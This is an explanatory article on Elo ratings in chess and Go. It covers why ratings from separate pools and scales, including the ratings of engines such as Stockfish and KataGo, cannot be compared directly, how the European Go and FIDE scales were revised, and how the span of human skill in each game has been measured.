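# Comparing skill ratings across games: the human Elo range in chess and Go, and what it says about the strength of AI programs

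## What a rating measures, and how chess and Go differ as contests

An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, developed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and other organizations have since applied it to Go, football, tennis, online games and computer programs.

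Ratings on different scales cannot be compared directly, and this applies to the ratings of engines, the programs that play chess or Go. On 5 September 2026, the chess engine Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on one of the lists in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, which Banks (2026) posted for CCRL, a volunteer group that plays engines against one another. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, the Go forum users lightvector and ez4u discussed an older version of the Go engine KataGo that was rated about 13,227 on KataGo's own scale. These two ratings give no basis for concluding that KataGo is stronger than Stockfish, let alone three times as strong.

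Ratings in chess and Go are not directly comparable. If they were, a human would have outranked the best chess programs in 2017. The World Economic Forum (2017) gave the rating of Ke Jie, then the strongest human Go player, as about 3,700. According to the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017), DeepMind's program AlphaZero stayed under 3,500 in chess, already several hundred points above any human chess player. Nobody would conclude from these ratings that Ke Jie was stronger than AlphaZero at any game both could play.

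*Truth From Zero?* also makes a more careful comparison, between the programs' leads over humans. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had a rating of 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, while AlphaZero's lead over humans in chess was less than 700 points. Rating differences are at least the right kind of quantity to compare, but how much this comparison shows depends on what a gap in points measures.

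### From results to ratings

The usual rule for turning a gap into a prediction is the logistic formula

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is a player's rating minus the opponent's and E is the player's expected score, meaning the average result per game when a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a lead of 100 points the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should collect 64 points from 100 games.

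| Lead (D) | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score of the stronger player | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 100 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the last column by ten. The expected score can only approach 1, and it rises by just 0.08 between a lead of 400 points and one of 800, so large leads are hard to measure.

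The logistic formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons. The model gives each player a positive strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at s_A / (s_A + s_B). A player of strength 3 therefore has a three-in-four chance of beating a player of strength 1. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, multiplied by a scale factor and shifted by a constant: R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + c, where c can be any constant. Substituting two such ratings into the logistic formula gives the Bradley–Terry fraction.

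The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) derive the formula from win rates. Suppose that one player wins 75% of games against a generic opponent and another wins 60%. Their odds of winning are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the stronger player odds of 2 to 1 in a direct meeting, or a 67% chance of winning. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the winning chance depends only on the difference between the two players' log odds.

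The notes also explain why the formula divides the rating difference by 400. The American federation already used 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score about 75%. The exact exponent for 75% is log₁₀(3), or about 0.477. Rounding it to one half makes the divisor twice 200, so a 200-point lead predicts a score of 76%.

FIDE uses a printed table based on Elo's own calculations with the normal, bell-shaped curve. Its rating regulations describe the scale as "an arbitrary one" (FIDE, 2023). The table and the logistic formula agree to two decimals for rating differences up to 200 points, and at 400 points the table gives 0.92 and the formula 0.91. The two differ more at higher scores. A player who scores 99% is 677 points ahead by the table and 798 by the formula. The size of a lead of many hundreds of points therefore depends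 partly on which curve is used.

Ratings move after play by the rule

R′ = R + K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score and K is a constant that limits how far one game can shift a rating. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, at 20 for most players rated under 2400 and at 10 for those who have reached 2400. Take a 1500-rated player who beats a 1700-rated player, both with K = 20. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the win brings 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points, and the loser gives up the same amount. A draw would have brought the weaker player 5.2 points, and a loss would have cost 4.8. After the win the gap is about 170 points instead of 200, and the weaker player's expected score in the next game rises to 0.27.

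The calculation uses only the result of each game, not the moves. Over many games, the rule pushes each rating towards the level at which the player's actual average score matches the predicted one. K controls how quickly ratings change. Berg points out in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that a few recent games can swing a rating when K is large. A small K makes the rating lag behind real changes in skill.

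The formula predicts chess results well, but not exactly. Berg checked it against about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or more. The player with the white pieces, who moves first, scored 0.04 more per game than predicted, an edge worth about 35 rating points. Favourites scored slightly less than predicted, and when White played an opponent rated 417 points lower, this shortfall cancelled White's advantage. In nearly 100,000 games between strong engines, Berg found that favourites did better than predicted. Even within chess, then, the same rating gap corresponds to slightly different scores in different populations.

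Ratings that give each player a single number cannot represent intransitive results, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. KataGo's developers play rating games between a variety of the program's versions to keep these rock-paper-scissors patterns from distorting the ratings.

### Why only differences count

Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list leaves every difference unchanged, because (R_A + 1000) − (R_B + 1000) = R_A − R_B. The predictions and updates therefore stay the same, and no future game could reveal the change. In the Bradley–Terry model, the same step multiplies every strength by about 316, which cancels out of the fraction that gives the win probability.

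The zero of a rating scale is therefore a convention. Each federation and website has set its own by assigning a value to some player, program or starting level, known as an anchor.

Because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary, a percentage difference or a ratio such as "three times the rating" carries no information about play. In an example from Krunic (2024), *Changes in FIDE Chess Ratings in 2024*, a player rated 1658 should have the same odds against one rated 1398 as a player rated 2658 has against one rated 2398. The gap is 260 points in both cases, which gives the favourite an expected score of 0.82, yet the first favourite's rating is 19% higher than the opponent's and the second's is only 11% higher.

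A uniform shift changes nothing as a matter of arithmetic, but Krunic's example also assumes that 260 points mean the same near the bottom of a list as near the top. That is a claim about real players, and it can be false. The University at Buffalo notes describe a case where it failed. FIDE's ratings predicted results poorly below 2000, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed the range from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1500 moved to 1700, and one rated 1900 moved to 1940. Unlike a uniform shift, this reduced the gap between them from 400 points to 240, and the favourite's expected score from 0.91 to 0.80.

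Rating differences are meaningful only within a rating pool, a set of players linked by games. The link can be indirect. If A has played B and B has played C, their results can be used to compare A with C. If no chain of games connects two groups, adding any constant to all the ratings in one group contradicts no recorded result, so the rating gap between players in different groups is undefined.

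A player who belongs to two pools can have a different rating in each. In April 2018, the American chess master Tatev Abrahamyan was rated 2366 by FIDE and 2473 by the United States federation. The gap can be larger for programs. The lists that Banks posted rate Stockfish 18 at 3829 as well as the 4093 quoted above. Both lists cover forms of chess with shuffled starting positions, but they use different sets of positions and are based on different games. They can't be treated as one scale, because the 264-point difference would then imply an expected score of 82% for Stockfish against itself, rather than 50%.

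Ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable just because they were calculated by the same method. The chess website Lichess makes this point about ratings from different servers in *Chess rating systems*. Guy Haworth, in a message quoted in *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (Silver, 2004), objected to comparing FIDE's ratings of humans with the ratings that the SSDF, a Swedish association, gives to chess computers. He wrote that Elo is the measurement system and not the measurement, "the 'scale' rather than the 'weight'".

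Chess and Go are an extreme case of separate rating pools, since a chess player and a Go player have no game in which to play each other. The pools for chess and American football are just as separate. In notes from the University at Buffalo, a chess player rated 2372 jokingly concedes that he does not outrank the Buffalo Bills, a football team that had an Elo rating of 1704.

### What equal gaps share across games

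If chess and Go ratings both use the logistic formula with a scale constant of 400, a 200-point gap in either game gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76. This allows a limited comparison between games. A program can dominate human players more heavily in one game than in another, in the sense that its expected score against them is higher.

With the 2017 lead of 700 rating points, a program's expected score is 0.983 per game, so the best human would score about 17 points in 1,000 games. With the 2017 lead of 1,500, it is 0.9998, and the human would score fewer than 2 points in 10,000 games. Nobody has played a match long enough to check the second figure, which is extrapolated along the curve in the region where the choice of curve matters most.

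Equal rating gaps predict the same score, but they can reflect different amounts of knowledge, effort or computing. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of computing speed may be worth about 150 to 250 points on their scale. They warn that the scale may be mildly inflated because it is based on more than two million games that KataGo played only against other versions of itself. A gap of 200 points on that scale may therefore reflect only a computer that is twice as fast. In American chess, 200 points is the full width of a rating class, and a human player has to learn more about the game to cross it.

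Even when two players' skill stays the same, the rating gap between them depends on what counts as one game. Suppose A has a 64% chance of winning each game against B, with no draws, which puts A 100 points ahead. If they instead play matches to two wins, and each match is rated as a single result, A wins about 70% of the matches and the formula puts the gap at about 151 points. Luck matters less in the longer contest, so the same difference in skill produces a larger rating gap. A game with many decisions may work in a similar way, which is a reason to look at how chess and Go are built before comparing their rating scales.

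### The two games

Chess ends in checkmate, resignation or a draw, after an average of about 40 moves by each side. In the tournament games that Berg studied, equally rated players drew between 35% and 55% of the time, and higher-rated players drew more often. Equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of the time. An expected score of 0.75 can therefore mean that the favourite wins three games in four and loses the fourth, or that it wins half the games and draws the other half. Elo's formula treats the two alike. Draws also affect how far apart the ratings of strong players can spread.

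In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. An average game takes about 240 stones, or 120 per player, which is three times the length of a chess game. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi usually includes a half point, as in 6.5, to prevent a tied score. With rare exceptions, every game has a winner, so a player's expected score in Go is their chance of winning.

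Go players measured strength with a ladder of ranks long before anyone computed ratings for them. A beginner starts at about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves. Stronger amateurs hold dan grades, which rise from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. There is no central standard, so a player ranked 2 kyu in one country may count as 5 kyu in another.

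Amateur ranks in Go are based on the handicap stone, a free move that the weaker player receives at the start of the game. One rank is supposed to equal about one stone, so a 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan amateur two stones should win half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart, and the full range from 1 dan to 9 dan is generally no more than two or three stones.

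An Elo gap between two players predicts their score when both start level, while a gap in amateur Go ranks gives the head start that would bring the score to one half. No theorem fixes how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth. Converting between them requires data on how often players one rank apart beat each other in even games, and the result may not be the same for beginners as for masters.

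## How each rating scale gets its zero and its units

Chess federations chose rating numbers similar to those their players already had, while Go federations chose numbers to match the kyu and dan ranks, so their points measure different things. An Elo point in chess represents a fixed change in the odds of winning, whereas a point on the European Go scale is a hundredth of a rank, and its effect on the odds depends on the players' strength.

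### Chess: numbers carried over from an older system

The US Chess Federation published its first rating list in November 1950, a decade before it adopted Elo's formula. Reuben Fine led the list with 2817. Kenneth Harkness, a tournament organizer, devised the method. He took the average rating of a player's opponents and added 10 points for each percentage point that the player scored above 50%. A player who scored 75% was therefore rated 250 points above the opponents' average for that performance.

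In Elo's formula, the same score corresponds to a rating difference of 191 points, so the new system changed the size of a point. Players had little need to notice because the 200-point classes stayed. Experts had ratings from 2000 to 2199, class A covered 1800 to 1999, and the classes continued downwards in the same steps. Zero is 2,000 points below the lowest expert rating, and nobody had to specify how well a player rated zero would play.

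Only 13 people have ever reached 2800 on FIDE's list, according to the University at Buffalo notes. US Chess ratings are usually 50 to 100 points higher than FIDE ratings for players of the same strength.

A federation can keep the same zero as new players join by rating them from their results against players who already have ratings. The US Chess rating specification (2025) also uses the player's age and any earlier ratings. Earlier ratings lose weight with time, since an old rating is a poor guide to a child who has been improving. For a player whose old rating was typical for their age, the weight falls by 30% in one year and by just over half in two years. It falls more slowly for players who were strong for their age.

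The English federation used a different unit until 2020. A win counted as the opponent's grade plus 50 and a loss as the opponent's grade minus 50, so one grade point matched one percentage point of score. The usual conversion was Elo = 7.5 × grade + 700, where 7.5 adjusts for the unit and 700 for the zero. A 10-point lead in English grades therefore meant a 75-point lead in Elo.

Chess websites mostly use Glicko or Glicko-2, relatives of Elo's system that also track how uncertain each rating is. A site can give every newcomer the same provisional rating, which is 1500 on Lichess. The stronger the players who join, the more skill a 1500 rating represents.

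### Go: ranks first, points afterwards

Go already had a unit of skill, the rank, and rating-system designers tried to preserve it. When East Germany's Go commission adopted Elo's method in 1989, it kept the chess curve that converts rating differences into expected scores, but found that 100 points per rank suited the existing ranks better than 200. It set 20 kyu at zero and 1 dan at 2000.

The European Go Federation (EGF) has published official ratings since November 1998. The European Go Database, its archive of tournament results, describes a scale called GoR, with 1 dan at 2100 and 100 points between ranks, so 15 kyu is 600, 1 kyu is 2000 and 6 dan is 2600. Professional grades provisionally run from 2700 for 1 dan professional to 2940 for 9 dan professional, in steps of 30.

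The whole ladder of ranks anchors this scale. New players start at the rating that belongs to the rank they declare. If they later declare a rank at least two steps above their previous best, the system resets their rating to match. Handicap games also tie points to stones, because the calculation treats H handicap stones as worth 100 × (H − 0.5) points. If a player rated 1850 takes five stones from a player rated 2400, the calculation uses a gap of 100 points instead of 550.

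The American Go Association places its zero between 1 kyu and 1 dan. In hundredths of a rank, a typical 1 kyu is rated −150 and a typical 1 dan +150, and the calculation skips the unused range from −100 to +100. The association assumes that, at every level, a player wins 83% of even games against an opponent one rank weaker.

Lists of professionals mostly ignore grades and use game results. The website Go Ratings fits ratings to the whole history of recorded games at once, so new results can change past ratings. The games determine the differences between players' ratings, but someone has to choose the zero. Ke Jie's rating of about 3,700 can't be compared with the EGF's 2940 for a 9-dan professional because they come from different scales.

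### Why a GoR point is not an Elo point

A handicap stone gives a head start of roughly fixed size on the board, but its effect on the result depends on how well the players can hold on to an advantage. Two beginners make so many large mistakes that one extra stone hardly affects the result, while two strong amateurs make fewer, so the advantage often lasts and decides the game. A difference of one rank also matters more between stronger players. *Rating System Commission* (European Go Federation, 2020) puts the chance of beating someone one rank stronger at around 20% for a 5 dan and close to 50% for a 30 kyu.

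The federation built this pattern into its formula. The version it introduced in 2021 comes from the work of Dave de Vos, a Dutch member of the commission who posts as gennan. He gave the constants in a forum exchange between betterlife and gennan, in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. The open-source library skillratings uses the same constants and cites the federation's rating page. The probability that A beats B in an even game is

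P = 1 / (1 + exp(β(R_B) − β(R_A))), where β(R) = −7 × ln(3300 − R)

The logarithms make this look harder than it is. After simplification, A's odds of winning are

((3300 − R_B) / (3300 − R_A))⁷

What matters is how far each player stands below 3300. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the odds and multiplying by 400 turns the result into Elo:

Elo gap = 2800 × log₁₀((3300 − R_B) / (3300 − R_A))

For a 2 dan against a 1 dan, the two distances are 1,100 and 1,200. Their ratio is 1.091, and the logarithm of that is 0.0378. Multiplying by 2,800 gives 106 Elo points. The table shows the same calculation at three levels, along with the result from the formula the EGF used before 2021.

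| Players one rank apart | GoR | Stronger player wins | Elo per rank | Elo per rank before 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kyu and 14 kyu | 600 and 700 | 57% | 46 | 99 |
| 1 dan and 2 dan | 2100 and 2200 | 65% | 106 | 174 |
| 6 dan and 7 dan | 2600 and 2700 | 75% | 187 | 232 |

One rank at 6 dan is worth about four times as much Elo as one rank at 15 kyu. A gap of 400 GoR points equals 195 Elo between 15 kyu and 11 kyu, where the stronger player wins 75% of games, but 493 Elo between 1 dan and 5 dan, where the stronger player wins 94%.

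A GoR point and an Elo point are the same size at a rating of about 2084, just below 1 dan, so treating GoR as Elo almost works for many club players. But a GoR gap overstates the Elo gap far below that level and understates it far above.

In other estimates, the value of a rank also rises with strength, but the amounts differ. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2021) collects several. The Go server KGS sets a rank at 148 Elo from 30 to 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan upwards. The point awards on another server, IGS, imply only about 50 per rank, with a median player of around 4 kyu. For professionals, Labelle started from a statistic that one extra point of komi changes the winning rate by 3.1 percentage points, or about 21.6 Elo. Counting a stone as 14 points gives 302 Elo per stone. He calls this a bold extrapolation, since it assumes that 14 points are worth 14 times as much Elo as one.

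Labelle also calculates that the American association's constant equals about 270 Elo per stone, which he considers clearly too much for weak players. The American model gives a 1 kyu an 83% chance of beating a 2 kyu, compared with 71% under the EGF's old formula and 63% under its new one. Anyone who converts ranks to Elo therefore has to say which formula they used.

The EGF formula also has a ceiling at 3300, which would be 13 dan, where a player's odds of beating any weaker opponent become infinite. De Vos took this level to be roughly perfect play and placed world champions near 10 dan. But the formula was fitted to European tournaments, where opponents are typically about 100 points apart and few players come near the ceiling. The Elo value of a rank is therefore much better supported at 1 dan than among the best professionals.

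### How ratings drift

The strength that a given rating represents can change even when the rating rules stay the same. When two players have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. Suppose a junior joins with a correct rating of 1000 and improves to 1600 over several years. The extra 600 points come from opponents who play as well as they did before. If the junior then quits, those points leave the pool of rated players. With enough such juniors, the rating of a player whose strength never changes will fall, which is called deflation.

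Newcomers who start too high can cause inflation. If one enters at 1500, plays at the level of 1200 and quits after losing 300 points, those points stay with the opponents. A player who quits with a higher rating than they started with takes points out of the pool, so whether the pool inflates or deflates depends on which flow is larger. Ratings in two pools with different newcomers will drift apart unless enough players compete in both to keep them aligned.

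The same Go rank can mean different strengths on different scales. In January 2021, the Go server OGS adjusted its ranks to bring them closer to those of the European and American federations. It projected in *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021) that its new 1 dan would be 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American one. A European 1 dan was therefore about a stone and a half stronger than an American 1 dan.

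Federations can counter rating deflation by adding points. In 2003 or 2004, the European Go Federation began adding a small bonus to ratings after each game. Its current formula adds about 1 point per game at 3 kyu, 4 at 15 kyu and 8 at 30 kyu, because weaker players tend to improve faster. In the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, jlt and gennan estimated that European players average about ten rated games a year. At that rate, the bonus allows for an improvement of nearly half a rank a year at 15 kyu and about a tenth of a rank at 3 kyu.

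A rating floor also adds points to the system, because when a player at the floor loses, the winner gains points but the loser's rating doesn't fall. It can also overstate the strength of weak players. Until 2021, the EGF recorded everyone below 20 kyu as 20 kyu, so a win against a complete beginner could count as a win against a much better player. The commission found that this distorted the ratings of players as strong as about 17 kyu.

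### The European revision of 2021

The commission's report gave the example of a player who was 2 dan in 2000 but might be only 1 dan in 2020 without having become any weaker. European grades had also moved away from those used in America, in East Asia and online.

A widening gap between two pools can't show which one moved, so the argument for European deflation rests more on the European results themselves. De Vos and his colleagues analysed about 20 years of games and concluded that the bonus was probably too small to match how fast players improved. They also found that the old formula overestimated how often the stronger player would win.

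The new calculation took effect in April 2021. Lorenz Trippel, the EGF's secretary, announced that a 1 kyu with 1992 points now had 2068 and could play as 1 dan. Players near that level typically gained 60 to 100 points and weaker ones up to 140, while strong dan players' ratings often barely changed. The rating floor dropped from 20 kyu to 30 kyu, which is −900 on the GoR scale. Some commission members wanted an even lower floor. Opponents of any extension argued that beginners' results are so random that rating them would give a false sense of precision.

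The revision also made individual ratings steadier by lowering the factor that corresponds to K, from 27 to about 20 at 2000 points. One player complained that a tournament that had once brought him 109 points was now worth only 59, and that improving players would take longer to reach a fair rating. De Vos answered that fast improvers should declare their new rank to trigger a reset. Some national associations don't allow this, so the problem remains for their members.

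A critic in the forum discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* raised the more basic objection that if some players have the wrong rating, the recorded results will understate how often favourites win when the rating gap is real. Suppose the weaker player wins 20% of games between players rated 200 points apart, but in a fifth of these games the opponents are really equal. The weaker player then wins only 12.5% of the games where the gap is real.

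De Vos replied that most games involve regular players, whose ratings are reasonably accurate. The critic then simulated ordinary rating fluctuations and agreed that their effect was negligible. Some players' ratings are wrong for other reasons, such as because they rarely play in tournaments. The critic thought these players mattered mainly for large rating gaps, where the prediction depends largely on the shape of the formula.

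The new curve has some independent support. Aleš Cieplý, who created the European system, had fitted the games of 1996 to 2001 and got the same constants, 7 and 3300. De Vos noted this in 2017 in *Revised European go ratings*, a thread with Uberdude and Pio2001. Cieplý attributed the mismatch with the official formula to the way tournaments pair players, and the EGF kept the old curve for another two decades.

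### FIDE's correction of 2024

FIDE faced a similar problem at the lower end of its list. The compression of March 2024, described in the previous section, amounts to the rule

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

for ratings from 1000 to 2000. It shrank every gap in that range to 60% of its former size, so FIDE changed the unit of its scale as well as the level, but only for part of the list. A graph of a player's rating that runs across that date shows a jump that no game produced.

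The blog post *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) argues that ratings have continued to deflate since the correction. It compares the distribution of ratings in June 2025 with that of March 2024 and finds a growing number of players near 1500 and a pile-up at the new floor of 1400. The pile-up shows that the floor hides differences between weak players. But the number of players near 1500 would also grow if many new players of about that strength had joined, so the distribution alone can't show whether ratings are still deflating.

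The number of players rated above 2700 has also fallen, from more than 50 before the pandemic to 31, according to the University at Buffalo notes. The decline may reflect rating deflation, a possibility raised in the notes, but it could also come from leading players getting older or retiring.

### Checking drift against the moves

Ratings fall both when a pool deflates and when its players become weaker, so we can't tell the two apart from game results alone. Examining the moves can help. Some researchers, including Kenneth Regan, the computer scientist and chess master behind the Buffalo notes, rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results.

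The general method uses a strong engine to evaluate each position and compare the move played with the best move available. A player who loses an average of a tenth of a pawn per move is more accurate than one who loses a fifth. Researchers can then calibrate these errors against ratings from a chosen period. If players rated 2600 today make smaller errors than players rated 2600 did in that period, the scale has deflated. Equal errors suggest that the scale has not changed.

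In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty in this way to compare world champions. Crafty was rated around 2700, no higher than the best players being compared, so they had to argue that it could still identify good play. Jean-Marc Alliot's 2017 comparison largely avoided this problem by using Stockfish 6, rated about 3300.

A stronger engine doesn't remove the other problems. Quiet positions offer fewer chances to go wrong than sharp ones, so a cautious player can look more accurate than an equally strong attacker. Modern professionals also memorize opening moves from engines, which lowers their measured error without showing how well they play once their preparation ends. The calibration uses ratings from a particular pool and period, so the method can only show drift relative to that starting point and can't supply an absolute zero.

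### What to ask of a quoted rating

The skill a rating of 2068 represents depends on the pool it comes from. A Go player with a GoR of 2068 is just below the average 1 dan. A chess player rated 2068 by FIDE is somewhat stronger than one rated 2068 by US Chess.

What a rating means also depends on its date. The 1 kyu player in Trippel's example had 1992 points before the 2021 revision and 2068 after it, from the same results. FIDE ratings below 2000 from before March 2024 aren't directly comparable with later ones. OGS estimated its distance from the European 1 dan before the 2021 revision, which raised many European players by most of a rank, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to later European ranks.

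A game's time control can affect how much it counts toward a rating, or whether it counts at all. The old rules in the European Go Database gave full weight to well-organized tournaments with at least 60 minutes of basic time per player, and half weight to club events with 25 minutes. They excluded very fast games because the results were less consistent. Berg notes that in chess, shorter time controls may bring a smaller K for higher-rated players.

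Comparing ratings across games also depends on what anchors each scale and what one point means on it. If the anchor is a ladder of ranks, both players' ratings need to be converted to Elo before the gap between them can be compared with one in chess. Multiplying the number of ranks between them by a single constant doesn't work, because a step at 6 dan is worth about four times as much Elo as a step at 15 kyu.

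## Measuring the span of human skill in chess and Go

The human span of a game is the rating difference between its best human player and a specified kind of beginner. If the beginner is about the weakest player a federation will rate, the span is roughly 2,800 Elo points in chess and 3,000 in Go. The figures people often use to compare the games, 14 levels of skill in chess and 40 in Go, make the difference look much larger because they are in different units. In the same units, the difference is small enough that a different choice of beginner can reverse it.

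### Three measures

The simplest way to measure the span of skill in a game is to subtract a naive player's Elo rating from the strongest player's. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) call this difference the game's playing-level complexity in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*. In practice, they use the best and worst of the set of players they have.

Another approach is to count how many levels of skill fit into the span. Bill Robertie, a backgammon writer, proposed this in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, and a slightly modified version appeared online as The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). The count starts with the best player in the world and moves down to someone that player beats 75% of the time, then to someone the second player beats 75% of the time, and so on to an absolute beginner. Robertie calls the number of steps the game's complexity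 number.

Cauwet and colleagues use a 60% threshold instead. They define depth as the number of players in the longest line in which each player wins at least 60% of games against the next. Robertie's number counts the gaps between players, so it is one less than depth at the same threshold. The choice of threshold affects the count far more. When the stronger player scores a share p of the points, the skill step equals 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) Elo points.

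| Stronger player's score | Elo points per step | Steps in a span of 2,800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.4 | 39.8 |
| 65% | 107.5 | 26.0 |
| 75% | 190.8 | 14.7 |

A given Elo range contains 2.7 times as many skill levels if a player at each level is expected to score 60% against the level below, rather than 75%. A count of levels therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which percentage was used.

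The span of skill in a game can be measured by the standard deviation of players' ratings, which is how far they typically lie from the average. Calculating it requires a large collection of results, but not identifying a champion or a beginner. The result describes the people in that collection. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) uses this measure to compare chess and Go with tennis, poker and other games.

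All three measures depend on which players we include. Cauwet and colleagues prove this with a contrived set of Go players. Each player has a number and begins by encoding it in stones on part of the board, then resigns if the opponent's number is lower. If the stones can carry b bits of information, this gives 2^b players, each of whom beats the next almost every time. The game then has enormous depth, even though all of these players are terrible at Go. A contest over who was born first would also be very deep by this definition. The measures make sense only for people trying to win by playing well, and even then they describe the skill those people have reached, which may be well below what the rules allow.

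### Where "chess 14, Go 40" comes from

Robertie's list gives Go a complexity number of 40, chess 14, Scrabble 10, and backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em poker 8 each. The Gammon Press puts the best chess players at about 2800 and a complete beginner at about zero, and counts a 200-point gap as one step, at which the stronger player wins 75% of the time. Dividing the 2,800-point range by 200 gives the chess figure of 14.

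The article has no such calculation for Go, and Robertie writes that chess, backgammon and hold'em are the only games on the list that he has real experience with. Forty steps, with the stronger player winning 75% of games at each step, would need 40 × 190.8, or more than 7,600 Elo points. The European Go Federation's current formula gives less than 3,000 points between a 30-kyu beginner and a 9-dan professional. Its older formula, replaced in 2021, made ranks wider but still gives only about 5,000 points when extended to 30 kyu.

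The figure of 40 follows if every rank is worth 270 Elo points, the American Go Association's value. The 28 ranks from 20 kyu to 9 dan then add up to about 7,560 points. But 270 points per rank is far too high for weak players.

The 40 seems more likely to be a count of ranks, since there are 39 grades from 30 kyu to 9 dan, which is close enough for a rough table. Robertie doesn't say how he got the number. If this inference is right, the list compares Go ranks with chess classes that are, on average, two and a half times as wide.

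Cauwet and colleagues also give Go a depth of 40, and they explain their calculation in more detail. They begin with a chain of ranks that the player S. Ravera built from EGF statistics and posted on a French Go mailing list. Ravera looked for ranks far enough apart that the stronger player wins 75% of the time. That gap was 400 rating points, or four ranks, among weak players and only one rank among strong amateurs. The chain runs through 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 1 kyu, 2 and 4 dan, and then every dan grade from 5 to 9.

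The 12 steps between these 13 classes, at 190.8 points each, add up to about 2,290 Elo points. This total is somewhat low because the chain can stop only at whole ranks, so some steps are wider than needed for a 75% win rate. The current EGF formula gives about 2,530 points for the same range. By these two estimates, Go has 12 or 13 steps at 75%, fewer than the 14 that Robertie gives for chess.

To convert the chain to the 60% threshold, Cauwet and colleagues multiplied the 13 classes by 2.7 and got 35. Multiplying the 12 gaps between classes instead would have given about 32. They considered 35 an underestimate and settled on 40, citing another set of Go ratings and Robertie's article. Forty is a reasonable depth for Go at 60%, though a little high for this chain.

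In the same column, Cauwet and colleagues list chess at 16, based on Elo scales and Robertie's article. In a line of 16 players where each beats the next 60% of the time, the 15 gaps cover only about 1,060 Elo points. If the best player is rated about 2880, the last would be a strong club player rated about 1820. The table presents its figures as lower bounds, so "at least 16" is true, but it can't be compared with Go's 40. By the paper's own formula, chess would have a depth of 33 if its span were 2,300 points, and the same depth as Go if it were Robertie's 2,800.

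The paper's figure for Go on the small 9×9 board has a similar problem. On a server where programs play each other, about 2,200 Elo points separated a program that moves at random from the best one. Cauwet and colleagues say this suggests a depth of 14, but their formula gives 32. This explanation is also a guess, but someone may have used natural logarithms instead of the base-10 logarithms that the paper specifies. A 60% step would then seem to be worth 162 points, and 2,200 divided by 162 is 13.6, which rounds to 14.

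In the forum thread *Playing other abstract board games*, a user called jts made the same comparison with a different threshold, counting steps at which the weaker player wins 35% of games. He found about 26 steps in chess and 58 in Go, then lowered the Go figure to 48, or perhaps 40, to allow for the different widths of ranks. He said his chess range ran from 300 to 2800, but those 2,500 points contain only 23 such steps. His Go figures relied on the EGF's old formula. The current formula gives 28 steps between 30 kyu and a 9-dan professional, which removes most of the lead he found for Go.

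### How widely players' ratings spread

Duersch and colleagues, economists at Heidelberg, wanted a test that courts could use to separate games of skill from games of chance. They reasoned that past results predict future ones only in a game of skill. They started every player at a rating of zero and went through the recorded matches in order, updating ratings by Elo's rule. The size of each update depends on a factor K, and for each game they chose the K that made the predictions most accurate. It was 104 for Go, 57 for chess and less than 6 for backgammon. In a game of pure chance, K would be close to zero and everyone would keep nearly the same rating.

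The chess data came from ChessBase, a commercial database of tournament play, and covered about 4.25 million games among more than 230,000 players from 2000 to 2016, excluding rapid and blitz games. The Go data came from the online server OGS and covered 222,334 full-board games without handicap among 25,888 players. The backgammon data covered 42,126 matches from a European website where people play for money.

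A player with only a few recorded games still has a rating near zero, whatever their strength. The main results therefore include only players with at least 25 games.

| Game | Players with 25 or more games | Standard deviation | Gap from 1st to 99th percentile | Favourite's expected score across that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3,165 | 278.9 | 1,299 | 99.9% |
| Tennis | 6,502 | 218.8 | 1,033 | 99.7% |
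| Chess | 71,345 | 171.7 | 869 | 99.3% |
| Chess with half the results random | as for chess | 44.9 | 235 | 79.4% |
| Backgammon | 780 | 24.8 | 136 | 68.6% |
| Poker, two players | 1,883 | 22.9 | 122 | 66.9% |

A Go player one standard deviation stronger than an opponent has an expected score of 83%, compared with 73% in chess and 54% in backgammon. This makes the spread of Elo ratings 1.6 times as wide in Go as in chess.

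Much of that lead may come from the data. Anyone can join a Go server on the day they learn the rules, while players in a chess tournament database have usually practised first. The chess data are therefore likely to miss many of the weakest players, which narrows the distribution. However, the chess data include the world elite, whereas most top Go professionals play their serious games off the server. The two effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from these data what the ratio would be if both games came from servers or both from tournaments.

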